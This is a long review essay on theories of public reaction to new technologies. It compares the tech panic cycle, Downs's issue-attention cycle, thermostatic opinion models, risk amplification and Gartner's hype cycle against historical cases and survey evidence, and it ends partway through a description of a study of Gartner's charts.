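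Suppose that household robots go on sale, half of all homes have one within five years, and no newer technology causes alarm. Under the ITIF model, worry about robots should fall during those years, fastest among owners. Under Orben's model, worry should hold steady until the next invention arrives, then drop among owners and non-owners alike. A yearly survey of worry and robot ownership could distinguish the two models. It would have to measure how much attention people pay to robots separately from how much they worry about them, since a newer technology might reduce only the attention.

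Orben also differs from Grady and Castro on policy. She wants governments to make provisional decisions early, watch the results and correct them, while Grady and Castro would have them wait for the last stage. She relies on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms become plain, it is so entrenched that controlling it is slow and expensive. But she thinks that banning a technology until someone proves it safe goes too far.

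### A panic that ended before the technology spread

RFID offers a direct test of familiarity because ITIF chose it as a case. Jordan Frith, a professor of communication who wrote a book about the tags, recounts their history in *Radio-Frequency Identification*, an article for the MIT Press. According to Frith, the consumer group CASPIAN organised protests that ended a trial by the clothing company Benetton in 2003, and Walmart dropped a plan for shelves that photographed shoppers as they picked up goods. At least four American states passed laws against compulsory implants. Other campaigns failed, including one by 39 privacy groups against tags in passports.

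Google searches for RFID peaked around 2007, when few shops used it. The protests then died down, and shops only later began tagging individual items on a large scale, with very little public reaction. Attention roughly followed ITIF's curve, but familiarity can't explain the decline, since hardly anyone had encountered the tags on things they bought.

Frith suggests two other causes. Mobile phones and web browsing may have come to reveal so much about people that the tags seemed minor by comparison, which is close to Orben's explanation. Or the protests may have frightened companies into adopting better privacy practices. He doesn't claim to know which it was. Either would produce the same decline in press articles, but they lead to different forecasts. If the fear faded because companies behaved better, a scandal could bring it back.

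### The panics people remember

Castro and McQuinn, Grady and Castro, Thierer and Orben all work mainly from technologies that people are known to have feared. Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings to encourage a calmer view of new technology, has gathered many such cases. Its newsletter page quotes an endorsement from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that this history "makes the pattern vividly clear".

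A collection of past panics can't show that fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades, because the collector left out the cases that didn't fit. Suppose 200 inventions reached the public in a century and 20 of them caused widespread fear, which faded in 15 cases and lasted or proved right in five. Someone searching for foolish old headlines will find the 15, probably class the other five as disasters or controversies, and never look at the remaining 180. Every panic in the resulting collection faded, although one invention in ten caused fear and a quarter of those fears did not fade.

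The writer Andrew Heisel looked at the articles nobody had collected. In *Americans Didn't Panic About the Telephone. We Didn't Need To.*, which The New York Times published in March 2026, he described reviewing more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone in its first thirty years. He found no evidence of panic, although he thought the telephone gave people plenty to dislike. The historian Claude Fischer had reached a similar view in his book *America Calling*.

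The telephone appears regularly in lists of panics. Techdirt's *The Inevitability Of Techno Moral Panics* (2011) includes it among the things that people declared evil a century earlier. *Mediaphobia*, Cashmore's timeline of media panics, dates it from the 1880s to the 1920s. Such entries are based on real quotations. Smithsonian Magazine mentions an early critic who warned against using the telephone for "twaddle between foolish women", and businessmen who kept their wives off the line. A few remarks like these can make a society look frightened when they are collected together, but among 40,000 articles they look like grumbling.

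Heisel's search has limits too. Headlines can miss what people said in sermons, magazines and letters, and his thirty years end in the first decade of the twentieth century. Orben quotes Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, who in 1935 included the telephone among the inventions that had alarmed parents, though she may have meant a later period. Heisel also studied only one technology. But he counted from a full set of headlines, which few writers on panics have done, and he found that the telephone, the first technology studied this way, did not belong on the list of panics.

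Some entries may be on the lists because the compilers mistook a disagreement for fear. In *On Thomas Edison, Technophobia, and Social Media Criticism*, the computer scientist Newport recalls that Edison wrongly opposed alternating current, the form of electricity that eventually won. Nobody at the time thought Edison was afraid of electricity, because he was arguing about which kind people should use. Newport sees his own criticism of social media in the same way.

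The telephone shows that a new technology need not cause a panic, but its absence from the record matters less when people already fear a technology. A forecaster then needs to know what share of such fears faded, how long they took to fade, and whether they faded before or after someone dealt with the cause. The missing evidence is in cases where fear lasted or proved justified, which people who collect examples of panics have the least reason to include.

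## The view that public attention fades before a problem is solved

Thierer guessed that some panics end because the media get bored or a new fear crowds out the old one. The economist Anthony Downs had built a model on boredom and competition forty years earlier. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that Americans seldom pay attention to a domestic problem for long, even when it remains serious and largely unsolved. He thought a sense of crisis usually comes less from changes in real conditions than from the way public interest builds up and wears off.

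### From alarm to boredom

In Downs's pre-problem stage, conditions are usually at their worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. American air pollution fits this well. Smogs in London, New York and Donora, Pennsylvania, reputedly killed thousands of people between 1948 and 1953, according to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Protecting the Environment* (1981). Congress passed its first national air pollution law in 1955, and that law funded research but set no standards. The commission judged that pollution was far deadlier in the 1940s and 1950s than in the 1970s, when it was a major political issue.

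Then something dramatic happens and the public enters the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. People are enthusiastic about solving the problem and believe the country can do it fairly quickly, partly because American voters expect their leaders to promise a quick solution. In 1965, 17 percent of Americans picked pollution when Gallup asked which three of ten problems most needed the government's attention. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 percent did.

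In the next stage, people gradually realise that a solution would take money and often also mean giving up something that benefits a lot of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of Americans like being able to drive where they want. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By this time, another issue has usually begun to alarm the public. The old one passes into the post-problem stage, where it gets less attention but occasionally revives, sometimes as part of a newer issue.

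Downs's two explanations for the decline lead to different expectations. If the main cause is that people learn what a remedy involves, interest should fall once they learn this, even when there is little other news. If the main cause is competition from other news, interest should fall when a bigger story arrives and could recover when that story ends. Downs thought the two causes usually worked together, which is plausible but means that a decline at almost any time would fit his account.

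He limited his claim to problems that generally share three features to some degree. The sufferers are a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population. The arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is, as when television stopped showing riots every night and people lost interest in their causes.

Smoke from steel mills met the first two conditions in many towns. Smoke meant wages, and a barber in a Pennsylvania steel city said, "When smoke is pouring, people get a haircut." In Gary, Indiana, officials feared that U.S. Steel would move work to other mills if the city restricted its emissions, and the city had no air pollution ordinance until 1962. The economy, by contrast, affects nearly everyone. According to Thingfinder, the blog that reprints part of Downs's article, economic conditions are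 a perennial concern in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problem, while most other issues come and go.

### Attention without approval

Downs's cycle describes how much attention the public gives a problem. In his own example, the environment, attention fell but concern did not. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of American polls from 1965 to 1977 by the research institute Resources for the Future, found that people had mostly stopped naming pollution when asked for the biggest problems. But when Louis Harris's polls asked about air pollution directly, the share calling it "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in late 1976. For water pollution, it rose from 40 to 67 percent.

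Support for environmental policy also held up fairly well. In 1977, 47 percent of Americans thought the country was spending too little on the environment and 11 percent thought it was spending too much. Support for extra spending had recently weakened, and people were willing to accept more strip mining to get coal. Even so, the drop in attention did not mean that voters had turned against environmental law.

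In Britain, too, Clifford and Lowe's *The Countryside in 1980* (1980) reported that the alarm of a decade earlier had diminished while support for the environmental movement remained strong. By the mid-1990s, according to Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*, few Americans voted on the environment in national elections, but the issue had become more influential in state and local politics, where people faced particular choices between competing interests. A national survey can therefore miss places where an issue still matters.

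### Counting agencies

Downs didn't measure the pattern he thought he saw in public attention to ecology. To test whether it held across American government, Peters and Hogwood used changes to federal organisations as a sign of how much attention the government gave each subject. They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them into policy areas such as defence, health and energy.

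Almost every area had one clear peak decade. For instance, two-thirds of the changes in environmental organisations took place in the 1970s, and 61 percent of those in defence in the 1940s. Changes in natural resources were more spread out, with 26 percent in the 1930s, 8 percent in the 1950s and 29 percent in the 1970s.

Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked about the country's most important problem. Twelve of their policy areas came up in the answers. In seven, government activity and public concern peaked in the same decade, and in four, government activity peaked in the following decade. Government acted first only in social welfare. This is reasonable evidence that attention comes in waves and that government responds to them.

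A count by decade is weaker evidence for Downs's explanation, because it can't show whether interest lasted two years or eight, or whether people had learned the cost of a solution before they lost interest. Some of the peaks also had obvious outside causes. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that public boredom could hardly explain why the Second World War faded as an issue.

### Counting newspaper articles

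Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, tested the model on a technology, using 767 articles about genetically modified crops that The New York Times and The Washington Post published between 1978 and 2004. Coverage reached a small peak of 31 articles in 1987, stayed below 20 a year for most of the 1990s, and then rose to a much higher peak in 2000. That September, campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells, and food companies recalled millions of boxes.

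Nisbet and Huge called the result a "classic Downsian pattern", and the shape of the coverage does match. The rest of the model is harder to find. Polls showed little public concern about modified crops even in 2000, so coverage peaked without much public alarm, and there was no euphoria to give way to a sense of the cost of solving the problem. Surveys are better evidence than newspapers of what people thought of modified food over the longer run.

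Their data are more useful for explaining why some peaks are so low. In 2000, the two papers ran 155 articles on plant biotechnology, 324 on the Human Genome Project and more than a thousand on the presidential election. The StarLink story broke during that campaign and then competed for coverage with the disputed vote count in Florida. It was also covered mostly by business and science reporters, who wrote about markets and regulations. Political and general reporters wrote 12 percent of the articles on modified crops in their peak years, compared with 25 percent of those on stem cell research in 2001, when stem cells became a major political fight.

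Nisbet and Huge argue that public attention depends partly on where officials make the decisions. When agencies decide, they hear mainly from scientists and companies, the arguments are technical, and journalists have little to report as a story. If opponents can move the decision to Congress, more groups join in and journalists have a conflict to follow. Companies that like the existing rules therefore have a reason to keep the subject dull. Downs wrote very little about people who work to raise or lower attention, which seems to be a gap in his model.

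### Issues that stayed in the news

AIDS doesn't fit the pattern nearly as well. In the 23 months after doctors first reported the disease in June 1981, three leading American newspapers and the three television networks carried only 59 stories about it. Their coverage then rose in steps to averages of about 24, 112 and 168 stories a month, and by the end of 1988 they had carried 6,694.

Each step followed events that changed the focus of the story. In May 1983, a medical journal's editorial wrongly suggested that ordinary household contact might spread AIDS. In the summer of 1985, the public learned that the actor Rock Hudson had AIDS, and a dispute began over whether Ryan White, a 13-year-old Indiana boy with the disease, could attend school. From early 1987, people argued about compulsory testing and privacy.

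Individual topics within the coverage did rise and fall much as Downs would have expected. Stories about medical research dominated the early years and later gave way to stories about government policy, while stories about children with AIDS came in bursts. As one topic declined, another usually took over, which kept the disease in the news. The boundaries between topics are rough, since the five coders who sorted the stories into 13 categories agreed only 67 percent of the time. The epidemic was also growing throughout the period, and a problem that keeps getting worse gives journalists something new to report.

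The AIDS case makes the model harder to test because the result depends on how the issue is defined. In the same newspapers, coverage of "children with AIDS" follows a cycle, while coverage of "AIDS" rises for years. Unless forecasters define the issue in advance, they can interpret either result as fitting the model.

Gun control raises a similar difficulty. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quoted the political scientist Danny Hayes as saying that coverage of an event like a mass shooting inevitably declines unless new events keep journalists interested. That exception proved important for gun control. Eleven years later, the *Perspectives on Politics* article *Why do issues whose time has come stick around* used gun control as its example of an issue that had kept the public's attention.

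Environmental coverage since the 1970s has followed more than one pattern. Barkemeyer and Holt (2011), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, found a clear upward trend across 112 newspapers worldwide. They considered whether the trend was better described by attention cycles or by "punctuated equilibrium", in which long stable periods end in sudden jumps. Coverage of climate change has gone through repeated cycles, while coverage of sustainable development has tended to jump and then stay at the new level. Hulme (2022) asked *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* after the broadcaster Sky downgraded its daily climate programme, which had run for only a year.

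If an issue can go through the cycle more than once, it is easy to fit the model to events after they happen, as with the tech panic cycle. According to Power Line, a conservative American blog, Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most, so a long period of concern is also hard to count as evidence against his model.

### Critics of the cycle

Some critics think Downs neglected the links between issues. He presented new issues mainly as rivals for attention, but one issue can also draw attention to another. For example, growing coverage of climate change increased coverage of biodiversity and cleaner technology. Campaigners sometimes try to create such links, as the ecologist Jane Goodall did when she connected genetically modified crops to childhood obesity and the survival of traditional farmers.

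Others think the model has too many stages, and the tests support them. The counts show attention rising, falling and sometimes settling at a higher level. None of the tests measured whether people became euphoric about a solution and then learned its cost, so the two middle stages are based mostly on Downs's impressions.

Using attention to explain itself is also circular. News stories, new laws and pressure group activity all increase when an issue gains attention, and each encourages the others. They are signs of rising interest as much as causes of it, so they don't explain why the rise began or ended.

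### What the peak leaves behind

Downs wrote that agencies, programmes and policies from the years of high interest "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on, although critics also say he overlooked how new institutions can sustain attention. His example of this persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created early in the War on Poverty in the 1960s, which still existed in 1972 after poverty had faded as a public issue. He expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort on average than those the public had never discovered.

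Peters and Hogwood found some evidence that government stays more active in a policy area after a peak. In five areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The average would be lower if it included housing, where activity also peaked in the 1940s but was about the same in later decades as in the 1930s. Particular organisations often didn't survive. In commerce, replacements made up 38 percent of the changes in the 1930s, when the government was creating many new bodies, and 76 percent in the 1940s. An agency's name and structure may therefore change within a few years while the government stays involved in the subject.

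This suggests that anyone who wants a law should act while attention is high. If Downs is right, following Grady and Castro's advice to wait until a panic has passed would often mean waiting until there was too little interest to pass anything.

Rules made when public attention is low can also last. In 1986, the Reagan administration divided oversight of modified crops among three existing agencies and created no new regulations. The two newspapers in Nisbet and Huge's study ran 26 articles on the subject that year. The policy favoured industry, and it was almost unchanged after the StarLink affair. High attention may still make it easier to pass a law that companies oppose.

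### Applying the cycle to a new technology

Suppose a new type of home battery occasionally catches fire. It meets Downs's main conditions because it is useful to millions of households and dangerous to a few. His model predicts that hardly anyone will call it a national problem until an event such as a fire in a block of flats. The share who do might then jump from 1 percent to 15 percent, with most people expecting a quick remedy. Once they learned that safer batteries cost twice as much, or an election took over the news, the share might fall to 3 percent while the fires continued. If the government had set up a battery inspectorate in the meantime, it would probably still exist. The model does not predict whether people would like the batteries more or less.

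Several results would count against the model. The share might stay near 15 percent for years without another major fire, fall only after the fires had stopped, or return to 1 percent and stay there. Interest might also collapse before anyone had discussed the cost and without a rival issue emerging. To check, a pollster would have to ask the same open question about national problems every few months, and also ask how easily people thought the battery problem could be solved.

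The model could beat a persistence forecast only right after the jump. Before the fire, both predict that the share will stay low, and neither can predict when a fire will happen. Afterwards, persistence predicts another 15 percent and the model predicts a decline. But a forecaster who knew only that spikes in attention usually fade would predict the same decline, without needing five stages. To do better than that simple rule, the model would have to predict how fast or how far the share would fall, and Downs gave no figures for either.

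His conditions also exclude some technologies. If a technology threatened most people's jobs, as many expect AI to do, those who suffered would no longer be a minority, so years of public concern would not refute his theory.

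## The view that events, trust and policy move opinion, not stages

A forecaster using a stage model mainly needs to know how far a technology has moved along its path. Many political scientists and risk researchers instead expect opinion to change when a government passes a law, an accident happens, people stop trusting the authorities or a political party takes a side. These causes can occur in any order, so opinion need not follow a set sequence.

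This view easily explains curves that look like stages. One alarming accident, followed by a new law and ten quiet years, would make worry rise, peak and fade. A second accident in the fifth year would produce another peak, and a technology that never alarmed anyone might have no peak, like the telephone. A defender of the tech panic cycle has to call the extra peak a micropanic, whereas someone who thinks events move opinion can point to the accident. But that person can also find an event to fit almost any change afterward, so the risk of retrofitting is just as great.

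### The public as a thermostat

The best-tested theory of this kind concerns government policy. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed it in 1995, and Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When there is less of a policy than people want, they ask for more. As the government supplies it, they ask for less. The model fits in one line:

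R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy that people prefer, P is the current level, and R is their relative preference, or how much more or less policy they want than they have. A survey that asks whether the government should do more or less about something measures R. If P* stays the same and P rises, R must fall.

Suppose self-driving lorries arrive on a country's motorways, and we rate the strictness of the rules from 0 to 10. A new law raises the strictness from 2 to 5, and nobody becomes more or less worried.

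| Feeling about the lorries | Share of public | Preferred strictness (P*) | R before the law (P = 2) | R after the law (P = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not worried | 20% | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Slightly worried | 30% | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| Worried | 25% | 5 | +3 | 0 |
| Very worried | 25% | 8 | +6 | +3 |

Before the law, 80 percent of people want stricter rules. Afterwards 25 percent do, but 80 percent are still worried and would vote to keep the law, because even the slightly worried prefer a strictness of 5 to the old 2. If Parliament repealed it, demand for stricter rules would go back to 80 percent. An analyst who saw only the question about stricter rules might wrongly conclude that a panic had passed and that the country no longer needed the law.

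Real surveys may not separate worry from policy so clearly. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic Response* suggests that people who tell a pollster they are very concerned about a subject such as climate change may only mean that politicians aren't concerned enough. If so, reported worry about the lorries would also fall after the law, even if people still thought the lorries were as dangerous as before.

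### How well the thermostat works

Soroka and Wlezien compared opinion polls with government budgets in a total of nineteen policy areas across the United States, Britain and Canada. They found strong evidence that public support for more spending drops after spending rises and grows after it falls, and that governments respond to these preferences. The strength of both responses varied with how prominent the issue was and how each country divides power among its institutions.

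Most people know little about government budgets, yet they respond to them. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019) argue in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness* that people only need to know whether policy has gone up or down, which they learn from the news. They searched 602,168 articles on defence in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1980 to 2015, and counted sentences that mentioned spending together with a word such as "more" or "less". The balance of these sentences matched the direction of the actual budget change in 29 of 36 years, and the two had a correlation of 0.56. In a 2022 Niskanen Center podcast, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, Soroka and Wlezien reported that the public as a whole picks up this signal, including people who aren't well informed.

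Defence is a favourable case, though, because the newspapers ran nearly 18 articles a week that mentioned defence spending, and a budget gives an exact figure for P. Safety rules for a new technology get less attention, and there is no agreed unit for how strict they are. Neuner and colleagues also point out that inaccurate coverage could move people in the wrong direction, and that researchers have found no response in some domains.

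### Party cues

In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) think most people follow policy even less closely than this. In their view, Americans know which party holds the White House and roughly what each party stands for, and infer the rest. For instance, President Obama's health reform relied on private insurers and resembled a plan that the Republican Mitt Romney had put forward in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as decisively liberal, because a Democratic president proposed it and Democrats cast almost all the votes for it.

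If people work this way, the thermostatic response depends on party cues, meaning regular signals that the two parties want opposite things. To test this, Coggins and colleagues collected 364 survey questions that pollsters asked a total of 7,693 times over about sixty years, and grouped them into 66 series by subject. They measured whether opinion moved away from the president's party each year.

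- On 21 subjects where the parties consistently disagree, such as taxation and health, opinion moved away from the president's party in 20, and in about half of these the movement was statistically significant.
- On ten subjects where the parties disagree only now and then, such as crime and Social Security, none of the series moved significantly away from it.
- On equal rights for black people, women and gay people, opinion became steadily more liberal over the decades whichever party was in power.

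Opinion on science and technology, one of the ten subjects in the middle group, moved *towards* the president's party by about 1.5 points a year. Opinion on regulation of business, one of the 21, moved away by about 0.4 points a year. A law on a new technology could belong in either group, so a forecaster would have to decide beforehand whether the parties had settled into opposing positions on it. Coggins and colleagues made this judgement for each subject without consulting the results, but they admit that it was partly subjective.

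When parties alternate in power, opinion can also swing in a way that looks like stages. Coggins and colleagues imagine a public in which a third of people want more government than either party offers, a third want less than either, and the rest fall in between. Under a Democratic president, only the first third ask for more. Under a Republican, the people in between also ask for more, so the share rises from 33 to 67 percent. It falls again when the Democrats return. This cycle continues as long as the parties alternate, although nobody has changed their mind.

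Party cues can also shape opinion on a technology that few people think about. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, found that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and that their answers mostly reflect partisan, ideological and cultural identities. Such opinions could change quickly if a party changed its position, even if nothing happened to the technology.

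### Why small accidents can alarm people

The first surge of alarm often comes before there is any policy to react to, so laws explain little of it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) seeks to explain why people sometimes react strongly to events that experts consider minor. Borrowing an idea from communications, it treats scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends as stations that can strengthen or weaken news about a risk as they pass it on. Each chooses what to pass on, adds an interpretation and connects the news to things people already care about.

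Kasperson and colleagues list four features of news that can amplify a risk: its volume, whether experts disagree, how dramatic it is, and the images its wording calls up, as "dump" does for a waste site. People then judge what the event implies about the future. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little lasting concern because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a genetics laboratory could cause far more, because it suggests that scientists don't understand the danger or can't control it.

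The effects can spread well beyond the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power around the world.

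The same process can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as risks that people underrate. Because the framework covers both alarm and indifference, an analyst can say after any event that society amplified or attenuated the risk, but can't yet use the framework to predict which will happen. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that whether such a theory could predict public responses "must await the test of time".

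### Whether coverage alone creates opposition

Allan Mazur, a professor of public affairs at Syracuse University, argued in the early 1980s that opposition to a disputed technology grows with the amount of media coverage, even when the coverage is balanced or reassuring. One possible reason is that a report denying a danger still makes readers think of it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted Mazur as writing that there was "considerable documentation" for the link between coverage and opposition.

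Mazur's hypothesis has the advantage of being easy to test, since researchers can count articles without judging whether they are hostile, and then ask people what they think. But in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, Gutteling (2005) pointed out that Mazur had measured public reaction only indirectly, through things like the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters. Demonstrations are also news, so opposition may have caused some of the coverage. Gutteling compared media content with public reactions to modern biotechnology, using data from an international project, and found no support for the hypothesis.

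American coverage of genetically modified crops peaked in 2000 without much public concern, which also counts against a general rule. The content of coverage may matter as much as its volume. *Relationship Between Media Coverage and Measles-Mumps-Rubella (MMR) Vaccination Uptake in Denmark* found a significant correlation between the amount of coverage and vaccination from 1998 to 2004, when fears about the vaccine's safety dominated the news. One possible explanation in the paper is that people rely more on the media for risks that are hard to relate to everyday life.

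### Trust in the people in charge

The same news about a risk can also alarm people more if they distrust the authorities. In one of three experiments described in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), 156 people in New Jersey read invented newspaper stories about barrels leaking chemicals near a town. In half of the stories, an official answered questions openly and residents were calm. In the other half, he refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the residents were furious. On a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (very serious), readers of the calm story rated the danger at 2.65 on average, and readers of the angry one at 4.96.

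That is a very large difference, but the official's manner may not have caused all of it. Readers of the angry story also learned that nobody outside the agency knew what was in the barrels, which is a sensible reason to be more worried. An earlier experiment used stories that differed less and let people reread them while answering. Its ratings for the barrels were 4.18 and 4.59, and the gap was not quite statistically significant.

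A third experiment separated the causes better by varying the behaviour of the agency and residents, the seriousness of a chemical spill and the amount of technical detail in the story. Making the spill about 100,000 times worse had very little effect on how risky readers thought it was. Technical detail also had very little effect, which is further evidence against Mazur. The agency's behaviour and the residents' anger did make readers feel more at risk, but neither changed what they said they would do. An actual spill might well have got more of their attention than a story about an imaginary one.

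### Does familiarity breed acceptance?

ITIF's tech panic cycle depends on people becoming less afraid as they get to know a technology. Researchers had already seen a similar pattern in surveys on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Few people had heard much about it, but those who had were more likely to think its benefits would outweigh its risks. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) gives the name "familiarity hypothesis" to the idea that support will therefore grow as awareness spreads.

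The surveys can't show whether learning about nanotechnology makes people like it, or whether people who like technology are more likely to read about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this with an experiment in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. They gave about 1,500 Americans a short definition of nanotechnology, and about 350 others the same definition plus one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. If familiarity led to acceptance, the second group should have been more positive.

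Instead, people who read the extra paragraphs split according to their values. Those who favoured individual freedom and established hierarchies tended to see less danger than those who favoured equality and collective responsibility. Kahan and colleagues explain that people more easily believe an activity is safe if they already approve of it. They concluded that the link between familiarity and approval in the surveys was spurious, because people's values probably influenced both.

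Learning more can also make people less accepting. In November 2018, news broke that a Chinese scientist had edited the genes of twin babies. *Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology* compares surveys from Japan before and after the news. Exposure to coverage about editing fertilised human eggs raised the probability of an unfavourable impression by 12 percentage points in 2018 and by 29 points in 2019. Exposure to coverage of medical uses still made a favourable impression more likely, but the effect fell from 26.2 points to 13.5.

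These studies are strong evidence against the idea that awareness alone brings acceptance, but weaker evidence against Grady and Castro, who were writing about use. Reading two paragraphs about nanotechnology is very different from using a machine for five years, and hardly anyone in Japan had used gene editing. Kasperson and colleagues note that direct experience can work either way, since driving reassures people about cars but living through a tornado makes people more afraid of tornadoes. A fair test would give a randomly chosen group early access to a product and compare their worry a year later with that of people still waiting for it. Comparing users with non-users has the same flaw as the nanotechnology surveys, because people who were never afraid are more likely to buy the product.

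### When causes can be forecast

The claim that events move opinion becomes a forecast only if someone can measure the cause beforehand and state its date and expected effect. The thermostat model meets these conditions best, because laws have published start dates. Before the law on self-driving lorries took effect, a forecaster could predict that the share of people wanting stricter rules would fall by at least 20 points within a year, while the share who were worried would change by less than five points. If worry also fell sharply, that would favour the tech panic cycle or the Breakthrough Institute's reading of such questions.

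The forecaster must also say in advance whether P* will change. Otherwise the formula fits any result, because a fall in demand for rules can be explained by a rise in P, and if demand doesn't fall, the forecaster can say that P* rose too.

Election dates are also known in advance, but the movements that Coggins and colleagues found are small. At 0.4 points a year, opinion on regulating business would move less than two points in a four-year presidential term, which is within the sampling error of most surveys. A forecaster who predicted this direction would probably be right over several decades, but would have trouble beating a forecast that next year's opinion will match this year's.

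Accidents are much harder to forecast. Suppose 40 percent of people oppose a technology, a serious accident would raise this to 55 percent, and the chance of an accident is 10 percent a year. The chance of at least one accident in two years is then 19 percent. If the forecaster has to give a single number for two years from now, 40 percent is the most likely to be right, which is the persistence forecast. Knowing that accidents raise opposition helps only if the forecast can include the 19 percent chance of a jump, or once an accident has happened.

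Even a list of possible accidents would miss some causes. Vasi, Walker and Johnson found in *No Fracking Way!* that the documentary *Gasland* increased online searches and news coverage about fracking, a method of extracting gas by fracturing rock. Local screenings contributed to protests, which affected whether towns halted drilling. Someone studying opinion on fracking in 2005 could not have known the film was coming.

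The size of the response is also uncertain. Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared front-page stories in The New York Times with congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. An extra story had a larger effect on the number of hearings during a "media storm", a sudden, large increase in coverage, than at other times. An estimate based on quiet years would therefore be too low for the weeks after a major accident, when legislators are most likely to act.

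Researchers could still use social amplification to make useful forecasts if they measured the relevant conditions before an event. For example, they could measure trust in a technology's regulators in several countries and predict that the next widely reported accident will raise opposition most where trust is lowest. They could test this prediction without knowing in advance when the accident would happen.

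## How often technologies have followed the hype curve

The hype cycle is the easiest stage model to check against history. Gartner has published its charts since 1995, so anyone who collects them can trace what happened to a technology after the firm placed it on the curve, though for years hardly anyone tried. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had struggled to verify the curve by experiment, while its popularity with companies seemed to "self-justify its validity".

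### Going back through the charts

Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, searched for a retrospective of the hype cycle charts, found nothing useful and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). It begins with the first chart, from 1995. Some of the technologies on that chart, such as object-oriented programming (a way of organising software), had since become so common that nobody remarked on them any more. Emergent computing had vanished from public view. Speech recognition had seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

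Mullany also went through all seventeen of Gartner's annual charts for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. Icon Ventures said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". Mullany thought people believed in the curve because it has the plot of a hero's journey, and because they remember that the products they use today were once overhyped but forget the overhyped products that disappeared.

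The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. Using Gartner's placements and its own calculations, it estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

Railways and the internet fit the full curve, since both spread widely after a crash. Cloud computing grew fairly steadily, without euphoria or a bust. So did social media, where the number of users kept rising even as companies such as Myspace failed. Carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home went from boom to bust without recovering.

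These figures are rough. The Economist did not publish how many technologies it counted or how it decided that one had reached widespread adoption, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania warned in the same article that such "vibe-based data" can't support definite conclusions. Mullany's result and The Economist's also aren't independent, since both rely on Gartner's charts. Still, in both results, most technologies on the charts don't go through every stage of the curve.

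### A study that found the opposite

One study seems to contradict them. According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), Kaivo-oja analysed 151 emerging technologies in 2020 and found that most went through all five phases before being widely accepted.

The disagreement may partly depend on which technologies a researcher counts. By The Economist's figures, 20 of every 100 technologies complete the full cycle and only four in ten of those that enter the trough come out, so roughly 50 must enter it. If about 40 reach the plateau, as Mark Raskino estimates, roughly 20 must get there by some other route.

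| | Reach widespread use | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall into the trough | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Never fall into it | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A researcher who looked at all 100 technologies would find that a fifth followed the curve, while one who looked only at the 40 successes would find that half did, which is much closer to Kaivo-oja's "most". Anyone using the curve to predict what will happen to a new technology needs the first figure, because nobody knows yet whether the technology will succeed.

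The table assumes that every technology that leaves the trough goes on to widespread use. If one in five of them stalled later, more than 60 of the 100 would have to fall into the trough for 20 to recover and reach widespread use. The table also combines estimates from two sources that may have counted different technologies.

### Comparing the dots with news and searches

Gartner's charts show where its analysts thought a technology was, so checking their accuracy requires evidence from elsewhere. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through the firm's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. They tested three more closely: tidal power, solar panels, and integrated gasification combined cycle, a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it. For each, they compared Gartner's placements with the number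 of news articles, as a measure of visibility, and the number of online searches, as a measure of user interest.

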